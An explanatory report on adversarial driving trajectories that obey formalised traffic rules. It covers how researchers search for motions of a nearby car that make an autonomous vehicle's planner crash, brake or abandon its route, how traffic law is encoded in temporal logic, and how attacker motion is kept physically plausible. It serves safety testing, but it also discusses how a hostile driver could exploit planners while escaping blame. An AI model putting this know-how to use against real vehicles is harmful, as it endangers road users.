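# Adversarial driving trajectories that respect traffic rules: how constrained attacks on autonomous vehicle planners are generated, judged and detected

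## What a rule-respecting attack on a driving planner is

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or lorry that software drives, and the planner is the part of that software that chooses the vehicle's manoeuvre and path. Because the planner's choice depends on what other road users do, someone in a nearby car can influence the vehicle by how they drive, without touching it or tampering with its sensors. An *adversarial trajectory* is a motion of the nearby car chosen to make the planner fail. In a *rule-respecting attack*, that car also satisfies a stated set of formalised traffic rules throughout. The vehicle under test or attack is the *ego vehicle*, and the car with the chosen motion is the *attacker*, whether a hostile person or a test program controls it. Researchers study these attacks almost entirely in simulation, usually to find faults in planners.

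### From another car's motion to the planner's mistake

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes classical driving software as a pipeline. Perception turns raw sensor data into objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds, planning computes a trajectory for the ego vehicle, and control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Planning usually has layers. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes route planning, which picks the roads, from behavioural planning, which makes decisions such as stopping or changing lane, and local planning, which turns each decision into an exact path.

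Newer systems use a single network trained to go from sensor input to driving. Tesla's Full Self-Driving switched to this approach with version 12 in 2024. Many networks labeled "end-to-end" still keep structured internal representations of objects and maps (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). All of these systems have to respond to surrounding traffic, so they can still be attacked. Failures are harder to diagnose in a single network than in a system of separate modules, which engineers can debug one at a time.

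The mistake can start in any module. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks on the prediction module. In its example, the attacker drives straight but makes small deviations in its path, limited to one metre by default. The prediction model wrongly forecasts a lane change, so the ego vehicle brakes to let the attacker in, which could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. Across ten pairings of prediction model and dataset, the deviations raised the prediction error by around 150%. In 62.2% of the attacks, the forecast path moved by more than half a lane's width, which the researchers judged enough to change the ego vehicle's behaviour.

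Behavioural planning can also fail when perception and prediction are correct. Wan and colleagues found that a car following the ego vehicle, with no intention of changing lane, could make the ego vehicle give up a lane change that its route required. *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) describes a perception failure in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The attacker braked in front of the ego vehicle, then sped up and turned right, having blocked the camera's view of a bend for about a second. The ego vehicle carried straight on, mounted the pavement and hit a concrete wall. Song and colleagues argue that a human driver would have remembered the bend, whereas openpilot keeps only a few past camera frames. An "attack on the planner" may therefore exploit a fault further upstream that becomes visible in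 the plan.

Most security research on autonomous vehicles has focused on attacks other than adversarial driving. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) catalogues adversarial patches, spoofed and jammed sensors, and triggers hidden in a model during training. Those methods need equipment or access, and an investigator may later find traces of them. An attack carried out only through driving leaves just a record of how the attacker drove.

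In November 2026, an ordinary traffic operation in California showed how one car's motion can change a driverless car's behaviour, with no attack involved. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, highway patrol officers had stopped traffic to clear debris, and a driverless Waymo edged towards a gap beside them. One patrol car swerved into the gap, and the Waymo gave up and returned to the line. The Waymo's mistake was trying to get past the traffic break, and it responded correctly to the patrol car by giving up once the gap had closed.

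### Two settings and three goals

Two kinds of people have a reason to search for such motions. One is a hostile driver who wants to harm the ego vehicle and escape blame. Song and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the ego vehicle's control software, measures its speed and relative position with sensors on the attacking car, and rehearses in a simulator because trial runs on real roads would be unsafe and impractical. The attacker also wants to drive legally and avoid damage to the attacking car.

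The other is a tester, who has no blame to escape and needs failures that reveal something about the planner. Collisions are so rare in ordinary traffic that recordings contain few dangerous scenes. For this reason, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, regard generating such scenes artificially as crucial for measuring risk.

A hostile driver and a tester are solving the same search problem and may end up with the same trajectory. Wan and colleagues note that the unwanted behaviour could also arise with no adversary present, which makes it a safety problem as well as a security one. For the security problem, they consider only triggers that a person can easily control, such as boxes, parked bicycles or a car they drive, and leave out weather and buildings. An adversary can also choose the time and place, so the same fault does more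 damage. Obeying traffic rules protects the hostile driver from blame and helps the tester make sure that a crash was not simply the result of someone else's offence. A planner must also cope with drivers who break the law, so tests with lawful attackers cover only part of what it will meet.

The harm can take three forms:

- **The ego vehicle hits a third party.** This suits the hostile driver best, because the attacker's car is not in the crash at all. Of the 341 attacks that Song and colleagues found, 73.3% ended with the ego vehicle hitting another vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or a static object.
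- **The ego vehicle hits the attacker and is at fault.** An example is running into the back of a car that slowed down in good time. A driver who values their own car has little use for this outcome, but testers do. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, built their generator around it.
- **The ego vehicle stops or gives up its route.** Nobody crashes. Wan and colleagues call this semantic denial of service, after the attacks that make a website unavailable. They found nine such weaknesses in three planner implementations, and eight of the nine could keep the vehicle from ever reaching its destination.

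An attack can also cause less severe harm than any of these three. In *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), a two-car attack mainly reduced the ego vehicle's progress and its time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction.

### Why the search needs constraints

Without constraints, a search for the most harmful trajectory produces one that rams the ego vehicle. A hostile driver who did this would wreck their own car and could not plausibly deny fault, and a tester would learn nothing. *KG-ASG* (2026) lists lane violations, abnormal acceleration, off-road driving and pile-ups of several attackers as sources of false success. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) adds that a search for maximum hostility often ends in collisions that no driving policy could have prevented.

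So researchers pose the problem as constrained optimisation. Write τ for the attacker's trajectory, π for the planner under test, and H for the harm:

```
maximise over τ:   H(π, τ)
subject to:        τ is physically possible, lawful,
                   plausible for a human driver,
                   and avoidable by the ego vehicle
```

H may be the probability of a collision, the closeness of a near miss, or the progress that the ego vehicle loses. Few works impose all four conditions, and they impose them in different ways. A hard constraint rejects any trajectory that breaks it, whereas a soft penalty only lowers the trajectory's score, so an attack can still break the condition if doing so raises H by more than the penalty.

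*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows both a soft and a hard form of the condition that an attacker should move as a human driver might. If the goal is to maximise the probability of a collision, then by Bayes' rule the attacker's best next move is the one with the highest probability of a collision after that move, multiplied by the probability that a human driver would make it. This is the soft form, and a very dangerous move can still score highest although hardly anyone would make it. The actual method addresses this with a hard limit, considering only the 20 most likely moves out of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate.

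The first three conditions, possibility, lawfulness and plausibility, concern what the attacker does in the scene. The fourth, avoidability, requires that some other driver π′ in the ego vehicle's seat would have stayed safe against the same τ. The attacker therefore searches for trajectories on which π fails and π′ succeeds. Researchers disagree about how good a driver π′ may be. Chen and colleagues allow the best driving that the vehicle's dynamics permit, while Xiao and colleagues use reference drivers modelled on a careful and competent human.

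### Four conditions that papers often blur

A *physically possible* trajectory stays within the limits of a real car, which needs many metres to stop from 50 km/h and cannot slide sideways into the next lane. Waiting at a red light is *lawful*. Slowing down while looking for a house number is *plausible*, because people often do it. If a car pulls out 40 m ahead of an ego vehicle doing 50 km/h, a collision is *avoidable* because there is room to brake, but at 5 m there would not be.

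Any of the four can fail while others hold:

| Manoeuvre | Possible | Lawful | Plausible | Avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated car stops dead from 50 km/h in its own lane, with the ego vehicle 60 m behind | no | yes | no | yes |
| A driver fails to give way at a junction, well ahead of the ego vehicle | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A car on an open road speeds up and slows down every second, within the limit | yes | yes | no | yes |
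| A van changes lane late, but legally, to pass a broken-down car that it had hidden from the ego vehicle | yes | yes | yes | no |

The entries under "lawful" assume a short rule list of speed limits, signals, lanes and right of way. A fuller code might forbid pointless braking. For the last row, suppose both vehicles travel at 100 km/h, the ego vehicle keeps a two-second gap, and the van clears the lane 10 m before the broken-down car. The ego vehicle then has about 70 m to stop, but it needs about 83 m if it takes one second to react and brakes at 7 m/s². If the neighbouring lane is full, it will crash, although nobody has broken a rule.

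Experiments also show that human-like motion and avoidability are separate properties. Cui and colleagues removed the avoidability condition from their method but still limited the attacker to its 20 most likely moves. The share of scenes that a reacting planner survived fell from 86.5% to 52.7%, so human-like motion does not guarantee a fair test. A better planner might have survived more of the scenes, so 52.7% is a lower bound on the share that were avoidable. They then restored the condition and let the attacker choose from 100 moves. The planner still survived 80.1% of the scenes, but the gap between the attacker's speeds and recorded human speeds more than tripled on their measure. Most of these attacks were avoidable, but they resembled human driving much less.

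A crash can be avoidable and still require the attacker to move in a physically impossible way. Xiao and colleagues tested a simplified version of their generator and kept the crashes that their main reference driver would have avoided. The attacker stayed within limits on acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in only a quarter of those crashes, compared with 97.2% with the full generator.

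Inconsistent terms make this research harder to follow. Xiao and colleagues call an attack "feasible" if the attacker's car could physically make the motion, while Chen and colleagues and Cui and colleagues use the word to mean that the ego vehicle could escape. Zhang and colleagues use "natural" for motion that obeys physics and looks like normal driving, but they don't check it against traffic law. Song and colleagues list seven "physical constraints", which include obeying traffic signals and keeping to the correct side of the road. *SaFeR* counts a trajectory as realistic even when the attacker refuses to yield at an intersection, because people do drive like that. A reader who wants to know whether an attack respected traffic rules has to look for an explicit list of rules, since a "realistic" or "feasible" attack may still break the law.

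### Open loop, closed loop and the usual test beds

In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a trajectory for a recorded scene, and the tester compares it with what the recorded driver did. The proposal does not alter the scene. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle carries out its plan, the scene advances, and the planner plans again from the vehicle's new position. For attacks, "closed-loop" has the stricter meaning that the ego vehicle and the attacker react to each other at each step.

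Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give different results for the same planner. Guan and colleagues explain that an open-loop score covers only situations the recorded driver got into, whereas in closed loop the planner must deal with the consequences of its own errors. Open-loop scores also penalise a safe path merely for differing from the recorded one. *CriticalScenes* (2026) adds that a path that looks reasonable beside the recording may behave differently once the planner has to replan repeatedly. In the experiments of *DriveE2E* (2025), however, two of the planners did well on both kinds of test. The paper argues that open-loop scores keep some value when the recorded scenes are varied and difficult, but that closed-loop testing remains essential.

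An attack computed against a fixed recording can also miss if the ego vehicle brakes, so collision rates need careful reading. Cui and colleagues report a rate of 76.1% on Waymo's recordings, but their ego vehicle replays its recorded path and never reacts. They use a reacting planner only afterwards, to check whether the scene has a solution. *KG-ASG* instead runs the planner against each generated scene and regenerates the attack in further rounds.

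A few simulators and datasets recur in this literature. CARLA simulates towns and traffic and can run complete driving systems in closed loop; Song and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used it. MetaDrive is a lighter simulator that generates road layouts automatically and can also replay recorded traffic. CommonRoad, from the Technical University of Munich, is a collection of benchmark scenes for motion planning, with vehicle models and cost functions. The nuScenes dataset contains camera, lidar and radar recordings of city driving, along with maps. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains the recorded paths of road users, with an emphasis on scenes where they interact. Recorded cars don't react to the planner being tested, so a closed-loop test built on either dataset also needs a model of how they would have responded.

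## Turning traffic law into constraints a computer can check

German traffic law requires drivers to keep "a sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, in the translation used in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020). A court can decide after a crash whether 20 m was sufficient, but a program that tests thousands of attacker trajectories needs the threshold in advance. Formulas over positions, speeds and times therefore have to replace the legal text, and a rule-respecting attack is lawful only in the sense of those formulas.

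### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

Most of this work uses temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about order and duration. Signal temporal logic (STL) makes these statements about signals, which are quantities recorded over time, like the gap to the car ahead. Its smallest building block is the *predicate*, which tests whether a value calculated from the signals is above zero. For example, "the gap is more than 10 m" becomes gap − 10 > 0.

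Predicates combine through "and", "or" and "not". Three operators add time:

- *Always* requires a condition to hold at every moment of an interval.
- *Eventually* requires it to hold at one moment of the interval or more.
- *Until* requires one condition to keep holding up to the moment when another becomes true, and that moment must fall inside the interval. "Stand still until the junction is clear" has this shape.

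Mirror-image operators look backwards, which helps with rules such as "the car must already have stopped at the line".

A bare verdict of lawful or unlawful gives a search little to work with, because a trajectory that misses the rule by a hair gets the same verdict as one that ignores it. STL therefore comes with a *robustness value*, a number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and whose size is the margin. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) set out the standard definition in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*. Written ρ, it works from the inside of a formula outwards:

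```
ρ(gap > 10)         =  gap − 10
ρ(not A)            =  −ρ(A)
ρ(A and B)          =  the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B)
ρ(A or B)           =  the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B)
ρ(always A)         =  the smallest ρ(A) in the interval
ρ(eventually A)     =  the largest ρ(A) in the interval
ρ(A until B)        =  for each moment t in the interval, take the smaller of
                       ρ(B) at t and the lowest ρ(A) up to t;
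                       then take the largest of these results
```

Suppose a simulator records the gap between two cars once a second for six readings:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 14 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Margin over 10 m | +4 | +2 | −1 | −2 | +1 | +3 |
| Best margin from now to 2 s later | +4 | +2 | +1 | +3 | +3 | +3 |

The score for the rule "the gap is always more than 10 m" is the smallest number in the margin row, −2, so the trajectory breaks the rule by 2 m. A more forgiving rule requires the gap to return above 10 m within 2 s whenever it becomes too small. In STL this is "always, eventually within 2 s, gap > 10". The inner "eventually" gives the bottom row, where the last two entries use only the readings that remain. The outer "always" takes the smallest number in that row, +1, so the same six readings that break the first rule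 satisfy this one by 1 m.

In an attack search, a hard constraint uses only the sign of this number, while a soft penalty also uses its size. The number is an imperfect guide in both cases. It depends only on the worst moment, so improving the trajectory anywhere else doesn't change it. If a rule combines a distance with a speed, the minimum also compares a margin of 2 m with a margin of 1 m/s as if they had the same units, so somebody has to choose a scale. Lin and colleagues use a variant called model predictive robustness partly to avoid tuning such values by hand.

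Several of the projects below instead use metric temporal logic (MTL), which has the same time operators but starts from statements that are either true or false. According to Lin and colleagues, a traffic rule can be converted from MTL to STL just by replacing those statements with numerical predicates.

### German motorways and intersections

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) took on German motorway driving in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They began with the traffic regulations (the *Straßenverkehrsordnung*, or StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. They then restated each rule in precise everyday language, so that lawyers could check it, and only after that defined predicates and wrote formulas. Their safe-distance rule, for a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at v_f, is roughly:

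```
always:  if the two cars share a lane,
         and the front car did not begin to cut in during the last 3 s,
         then  gap  >  v_r²/(2·10)  −  v_f²/(2·10.5)  +  0.3·v_r
```

The first two terms are the cars' braking distances, with decelerations of 10 m/s² for the rear car and 10.5 m/s² for the front one. The last is the distance the rear car covers in a reaction time of 0.3 s. A cut-in suspends the rule for 3 s so the car behind has time to reopen the gap.

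They then checked recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways against the rules. Only 62.9% kept the safe distance throughout, 77.9% kept to the speed limits, and 36.6% obeyed every rule tested. An attacker who must satisfy all of these formulas therefore obeys the law more closely than most of the recorded drivers. A model that learns human-like motion from such recordings will also learn a good deal of unlawful driving.

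The thresholds also allow some behavior that an attacker could exploit. On an open road, braking counts as abrupt under this rule set only if it is harder than 2 m/s². The rule against impeding traffic allows any speed less than 15 m/s below the permitted speed or, where there is no limit, below a suggested 132 km/h. A car with nothing ahead of it could slow gently from 132 km/h to about 80 km/h for no reason and still satisfy both formulas.

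Intersection rules are harder to formalize because the law uses vague words such as "endanger". *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, covers stop signs, traffic lights, the rule that traffic from the right goes first, priority signs and left turns. Three of these five rules share a definition of not endangering another vehicle. A car that crosses another's path must not enter the area where their lanes overlap if the other car will be there within 1 s, and must wait until 0.5 s after the other car has left. It must also not cause the other car to brake, which is defined as the other car being less than 15 m behind it and slowing at 1 m/s² or more.

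Because of the braking condition, whether the attacker's trajectory is lawful depends on how the ego vehicle responds, so only a closed-loop simulation can determine this. Suppose the attacker turns across the ego vehicle's path and the timing conditions hold. The attacker has broken the rule if the ego vehicle starts to brake 14 m away, but not if a more cautious planner finishes braking before the gap shrinks to 15 m.

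About 10% of vehicles in recorded traffic failed the stop-sign rule, mostly because drivers rolled slowly over the line or stopped just past it. The rules assume a clear view of the intersection and leave out pedestrians, cyclists and police officers' signals, so the formulas can't be used to judge attacks that rely on a blocked view or any of these omitted factors.

### Vague terms and two versions of each rule

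*Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger German project, in which researchers worked with a vehicle manufacturer and a law firm to review the StVO rules relevant to motorways. They found more than 160 such rules and formalised 111 of them, at least in part. Most of the rest only define terms. The formulas needed over 600 terms, about half of which the researchers assumed a vehicle could observe directly. Fewer than 60 terms could not be completely defined, and about half of those were vague legal concepts. But because a term can appear in many rules, only 62% of the 111 rules were completely formalised.

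The researchers handled vagueness by writing each rule twice. The distance rule applies "generally", and nobody can list every exception, though examples include convoys and cars moving off again after a queue. One formula safely detects compliance. It requires a sufficient distance from every following car outside a convoy, including cars that may have a valid reason to be closer. The other safely detects violation, and in the researchers' example it flags only cars outside a convoy that follow too closely while travelling faster than 10 m/s. A car outside a convoy that follows too closely at 8 m/s satisfies neither formula, so its compliance remains undecided.

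If an attack search rejects only *detected violations*, it can return trajectories in the open zone, and a court might condemn some of these "lawful" attacks. Requiring *detected compliance* excludes those trajectories, but also some lawful attacks. For judging the ego vehicle, the cautious choice is to report only *detected violations*, so that testers say a planner broke the law only in clear cases.

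Westhofen and colleagues use the term "congruence problem" for the difficulty of writing a formula that classifies a scene as a violation if and only if a legal expert would. They doubt that anyone will achieve this perfectly. Some mismatches arise outside the logic. For example, a lawyer may count a tram as a vehicle, but an engineer may have trained the perception system only on vehicles with tyres.

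### The same formula for the ego vehicle and the attacker

Most formalised rules are written from the autonomous vehicle's viewpoint, because they are usually meant to make that vehicle obey the law. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) builds a language for this purpose on top of STL and uses it to write down Chinese traffic law. The language's variables describe what a driver perceives, such as the colour of the light ahead or whether a vehicle with priority is approaching, so the same formula works on any map.

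Translating the law into formulas still required choices that the legal text leaves open. Article 38 of the Chinese regulations allows a car that has already crossed the stop line to continue on yellow, but it specifies no speed or time. The formula requires a car at the line to be moving within two time steps, a number the user can change.

The tool then searches for scenes in which the vehicle under test breaks the law. It lists the different ways to violate each formula, 82 in all, and uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most promising scenes, to push the robustness value of each violation upwards. (Because the tool scores the violation and not the rule, its signs are reversed. A top speed of 85 km/h under a limit of 80 scores +5, where the rule itself would score −5.)

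Sun and colleagues could express 57 of 60 relevant provisions, but the simulator had the maps and sensors to test only 24. Baidu's Apollo driving software broke 14 of these. Accidents also occurred in 173 of the generated test cases, 77 with Apollo 5.0 and 96 with the more aggressive Apollo 6.0. Apollo received perfect information about its surroundings in these tests, so misperception does not explain the failures.

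The guided search was only a little better than random generation. Across six combinations of scene and software version, random generation covered about 15 to 24 kinds of violation per run, and the guided search covered 0.75 to 4.75 more on average.

The 173 accidents are not 173 rule-respecting attacks. Each is a crash in a run where Apollo also broke a law, but the surrounding cars and pedestrians did not have to obey any of the formulas. To turn such a tool into a search for lawful attacks, a tester has to evaluate the rules a second time, with the attacker as the driver:

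```
ρ(rules, attacker)  ≥  0        the attacker breaks nothing
ρ(rules, ego vehicle)  <  0     the ego vehicle breaks something
```

The formulas need little change beyond taking a different vehicle's position, speed and surroundings as input. Song and colleagues do the first of these two jobs with a much shorter list of seven constraints on their attacker.

### Translation by language models

Writing these formulas by hand requires knowledge of both the law and the logic. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, had a language model draft them instead. The prompt contains worked examples and leads the model step by step from a traffic rule in English to an MTL formula, with a person in the loop. They report high accuracy on a dataset of rules they compiled from various sources.

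Three papers from 2026 extend the work to other targets. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* produces rules in PROLOG, a logic-based programming language, and *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* derives driving requirements for particular scenarios from laws and regulations. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* links language-model drafting directly to the generation of dangerous test scenes.

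Language models may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025). The survey describes a more conservative method in which legal experts write rules in a restricted form of English and an ordinary compiler translates them into logic.

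If a formula that constrains the attacker omits one of the rule's conditions, the attack search accepts unlawful attacks as lawful, and nothing in the simulated crash reveals the error. Running the formulas over recorded traffic is an easy way to look for such mistakes. Esterle and colleagues report that a public dataset helped them find errors in their own predicates. If half the drivers on a quiet road seem to break a rule, its formula is worth rechecking, although the German motorway figures show that sometimes the drivers really are breaking the rule.

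### One cut-in under several tests

A single lane change illustrates the choice between formalisations. Two cars travel in neighbouring lanes at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the attacker moves into the ego vehicle's lane, leaving a gap of 25 m. German law forbids endangering the traffic behind when changing lanes to overtake. Esterle and colleagues follow earlier work in reading this as a duty to leave the new follower a safe distance. Under this reading, the attacker obeys the rule only if 25 m is a safe distance.

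*Time to collision* (TTC) is the simplest test. It divides the gap by the closing speed:

```
TTC = gap / (v_r − v_f)      if the rear car is faster
TTC = infinite               otherwise
```

At equal speeds, TTC is infinite, so the cut-in passes any threshold, even at a gap of 1 m. TTC also responds slowly when one of the cars changes speed. If the attacker begins to brake at 2 m/s², a second later the gap is 24 m, the closing speed is 2 m/s, and TTC is still a comfortable 12 s.

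Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, starts from the worst case. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car, during its response time, accelerates as hard as it can, and after that brakes at only a modest rate. The RSS distance is the smallest gap at which the cars still do not touch:

```
d = v_r·T  +  ½·a·T²  +  (v_r + a·T)² / (2·b_min)  −  v_f² / (2·b_max)

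T      response time of the rear car
a      its maximum acceleration during that time
b_min  the braking it can be relied on to achieve
b_max  the hardest braking of the front car
```

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. With T = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 m before it responds and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs another 441/8 ≈ 55.1 m to stop, while the front car stops in 400/16 = 25 m. The required distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m, so the cut-in at 25 m fails the check.

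Other definitions of a "safe" gap give different answers for the same two cars. In their survey, Manas and colleagues mention a minimum of about 2 seconds' travel and the German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading in km/h.

| Test | Smallest acceptable gap at 20 m/s | Cut-in at 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | any gap | passes |
| Motorway rule of Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues | 7.0 m | passes |
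| Half the speedometer reading | 36 m | fails |
| Two seconds' travel | 40 m | fails |
| RSS with the values above | 40.4 m | fails |

The published equation for the 2020 motorway rule has no half-speedometer term, although the survey says the rule incorporates that formula. At this speed, the equation gives a safe gap about a fifth as large as the formula does.

Parameters matter as much as the choice of test. The RSS formula and the motorway rule have nearly the same structure, but they give distances of 40.4 m and 7 m, mainly because they assume different braking limits for the rear car. If the rear car in the RSS calculation can also brake at 8 m/s², the distance drops to 12.8 m and the cut-in counts as safe.

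An attack search looks for the most harmful trajectory that the constraints allow. Where a constraint rules out a more harmful trajectory, the search tends to end just inside the limit, with a robustness value just above zero. A small change in a threshold can therefore admit or remove a whole class of attacks, even though it would hardly affect a verdict on ordinary traffic. Two papers' success rates for lawful attacks are comparable only if the papers use the same rules and parameters.

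Failing the RSS test does not make a manoeuvre illegal either. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff point out that RSS has no legal basis because its rules do not derive from any national law. Researchers also use RSS to decide who caused a crash, which is a different question from whether the attacker broke a traffic rule leading up to it.

### Exceptions, conflicts and borders

Traffic rules have exceptions, some of which have exceptions of their own. Esterle and colleagues handle them by splitting each rule into a premise and a conclusion and adding "and the exception does not apply" to the premise. The German duty to keep right, for example, has several exceptions. It does not apply in dense traffic on roads with several lanes, although the law does not define "dense" numerically. It also does not apply in built-up areas, except on motorways. Outside built-up areas, on roads with three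 lanes in one direction, drivers may stay in the middle lane if there is an occasional vehicle in the right-hand lane.

A formula that omits a traffic rule's exceptions is stricter than the law. Applying it to the attacker excludes legitimate tests, such as a car that crosses a solid line with care to pass a stalled vehicle. It also flags lawful driving as a violation when used to judge the ego vehicle.

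Rules can also contradict each other. In Germany, traffic on a motorway's main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others merge alternately, in a zip merge. Esterle and colleagues note that the law does not present the zip merge as an exception to right of way, so the two rules conflict. A merging driver may not force their way in, and after an accident the blame is often shared. Merges at lane closures are therefore awkward for testing lawful attackers, because a crash there may have no clear offender.

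Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, give the simpler case of a red light that forbids a turn while a green arrow permits it. If a program requires every formula to hold at once, no turn is lawful at such a light. They expect that vehicles will have to rank rules according to the situation. The survey by Manas and colleagues describes a more general scheme called a rulebook, which ranks all rules in advance, for example by putting collision avoidance above staying in the middle of the lane. When an attacker is subject to a ranking, the ranking also helps define which attacks are lawful, because an attacker who may break a minor rule to satisfy a major one has more manoeuvres to choose from.

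Traffic law also differs between countries. Article 38 of the Chinese regulations lets a driver turn right at a red light as long as this does not hinder others. Germany requires a green arrow sign and a full stop first, while most US states allow the turn on red. German law includes the zip merge, but the Vienna Convention on which that law rests does not. A manoeuvre described as lawful in a paper is therefore lawful under a particular code, usually one that had already been translated into formulas.

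### General duties, recklessness and intent

Besides specific rules, traffic codes impose broad duties that are hard to express as formulas. Section 1 of the StVO requires road users to behave so that they do not harm or endanger anyone, and do not hinder or inconvenience others more than the circumstances make unavoidable. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff cite this section as one basis for their definition of not endangering another vehicle at an intersection. Their formula covers only the part of the duty that concerns crossing paths, using thresholds of 1 s and 0.5 s.

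British rules are also open to interpretation. Rule 170 of the UK Highway Code tells drivers not to cross or join a road until there is a gap large enough to do so safely. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) starts from an earlier formalisation of the rule in linear temporal logic, which fixes the order of events without clock times and treats "there is a safe gap" as a single true-or-false statement. The paper's own version uses a spatial logic, in which a safe gap is a stretch of free space on the junction large enough for the car. The size stays a placeholder because, as Alves and Schwammberger explain, it depends on the type of road, the weather and the brakes.

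Recklessness is even harder to capture in formulas, because it depends on the driver's mind as well as the car's motion. Under the UK's Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is dangerous if it falls far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and if the danger would be obvious to such a driver. The Act also takes into account anything the accused is shown to have known. A small drift within the lane might be harmless in front of an ordinary car, but a driver who drifts because they know it makes a particular autonomous vehicle brake hard on a motorway could be guilty of dangerous driving, even if the trajectory satisfies every formula in this section. German criminal law has a separate offence of dangerous interference with road traffic, which courts have applied to drivers who deliberately provoke collisions.

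Intent can also be part of an ordinary rule. The StVO forbids driving so slowly as to impede traffic "without good reason". The motorway formula reduces this to a speed threshold and omits the driver's reason, because a recorded trajectory contains only positions and speeds. A driver who slows because of an overheating engine therefore gets the same robustness value as one who slows in the same way to cause a pile-up.

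A tester can tolerate this loss, because the planner has to cope with the movement whatever the reason for it. But passing every formula in the list would not make a hostile driver's manoeuvre legal. It would only remove the easiest evidence against them, and a prosecutor would have to prove their purpose in some other way.

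## Keeping the attacker's motion physically possible and human-like

A trajectory stored as a list of positions can satisfy every traffic formula and still describe a car that jumps half a metre sideways between two time steps. Unless something prevents it, a search for harmful motion will find such trajectories, so generators need a model of what a car can physically do. Most also test whether a person would drive that way.

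### The vehicle model and its limits

The usual choice is the *kinematic bicycle model*, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. The car has a position (x, y), a heading θ and a speed v. The driver controls the acceleration a and the curvature κ, which is one divided by the turning radius. In the version that Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) use, each time step Δt updates the car in this order:

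```
v  ←  v + a·Δt
θ  ←  θ + v·κ·Δt
x  ←  x + v·cos θ·Δt
y  ←  y + v·sin θ·Δt
```

The heading changes in proportion to speed, so a stationary car cannot turn. In the simpler *unicycle model*, the turning rate is itself a control, so a stationary car could spin on the spot unless a separate limit prevents it.

The model needs bounds on its controls. Schumann and colleagues cap curvature at 0.2 per metre, which gives a minimum turning radius of 5 m. *SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes about 6 m/s² as the highest acceleration an ordinary car usually reaches. Many generators also limit jerk, because people rarely change their acceleration abruptly.

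The bicycle model does not include tyre grip, so sideways acceleration needs its own limit. It equals v²κ, where v is speed and κ is curvature. At 5 m/s, the tightest turn that Schumann and colleagues allow produces 5 m/s², which is hard cornering. At 15 m/s, the same curvature would produce 45 m/s², several times what road tyres can hold.

A search breaks the bounds most easily when it alters positions directly, because a small shift in position can imply a very large acceleration. If a dataset records a position every 0.1 s and an attack moves one position 10 cm forward, the acceleration estimated at that moment changes by 2 × 0.1 / 0.1² = 20 m/s². Altering the controls instead avoids this problem. If the attacker accelerates by an extra 0.5 m/s² for one second, the car is 25 cm further on at the end of that second and 75 cm further on a second later, and it could have driven through every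 point in between. The model is also differentiable, so a search can calculate how a small change in each control would affect the harm, adjust all the controls at once and cut back any that exceed their bounds.

### Small alterations that mislead prediction

Most work on this problem comes from attacks on the prediction module. These attacks slightly alter a recorded trajectory so that the ego vehicle's forecast is wrong while the attacker still appears to drive normally.

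In 2022, Zhang and colleagues introduced an approach that later work followed. To keep the altered motion natural, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of speed, acceleration and jerk in each dataset and required values to stay within three standard deviations of the mean. When an alteration broke a limit, they scaled the whole alteration down until the motion was within the limits.

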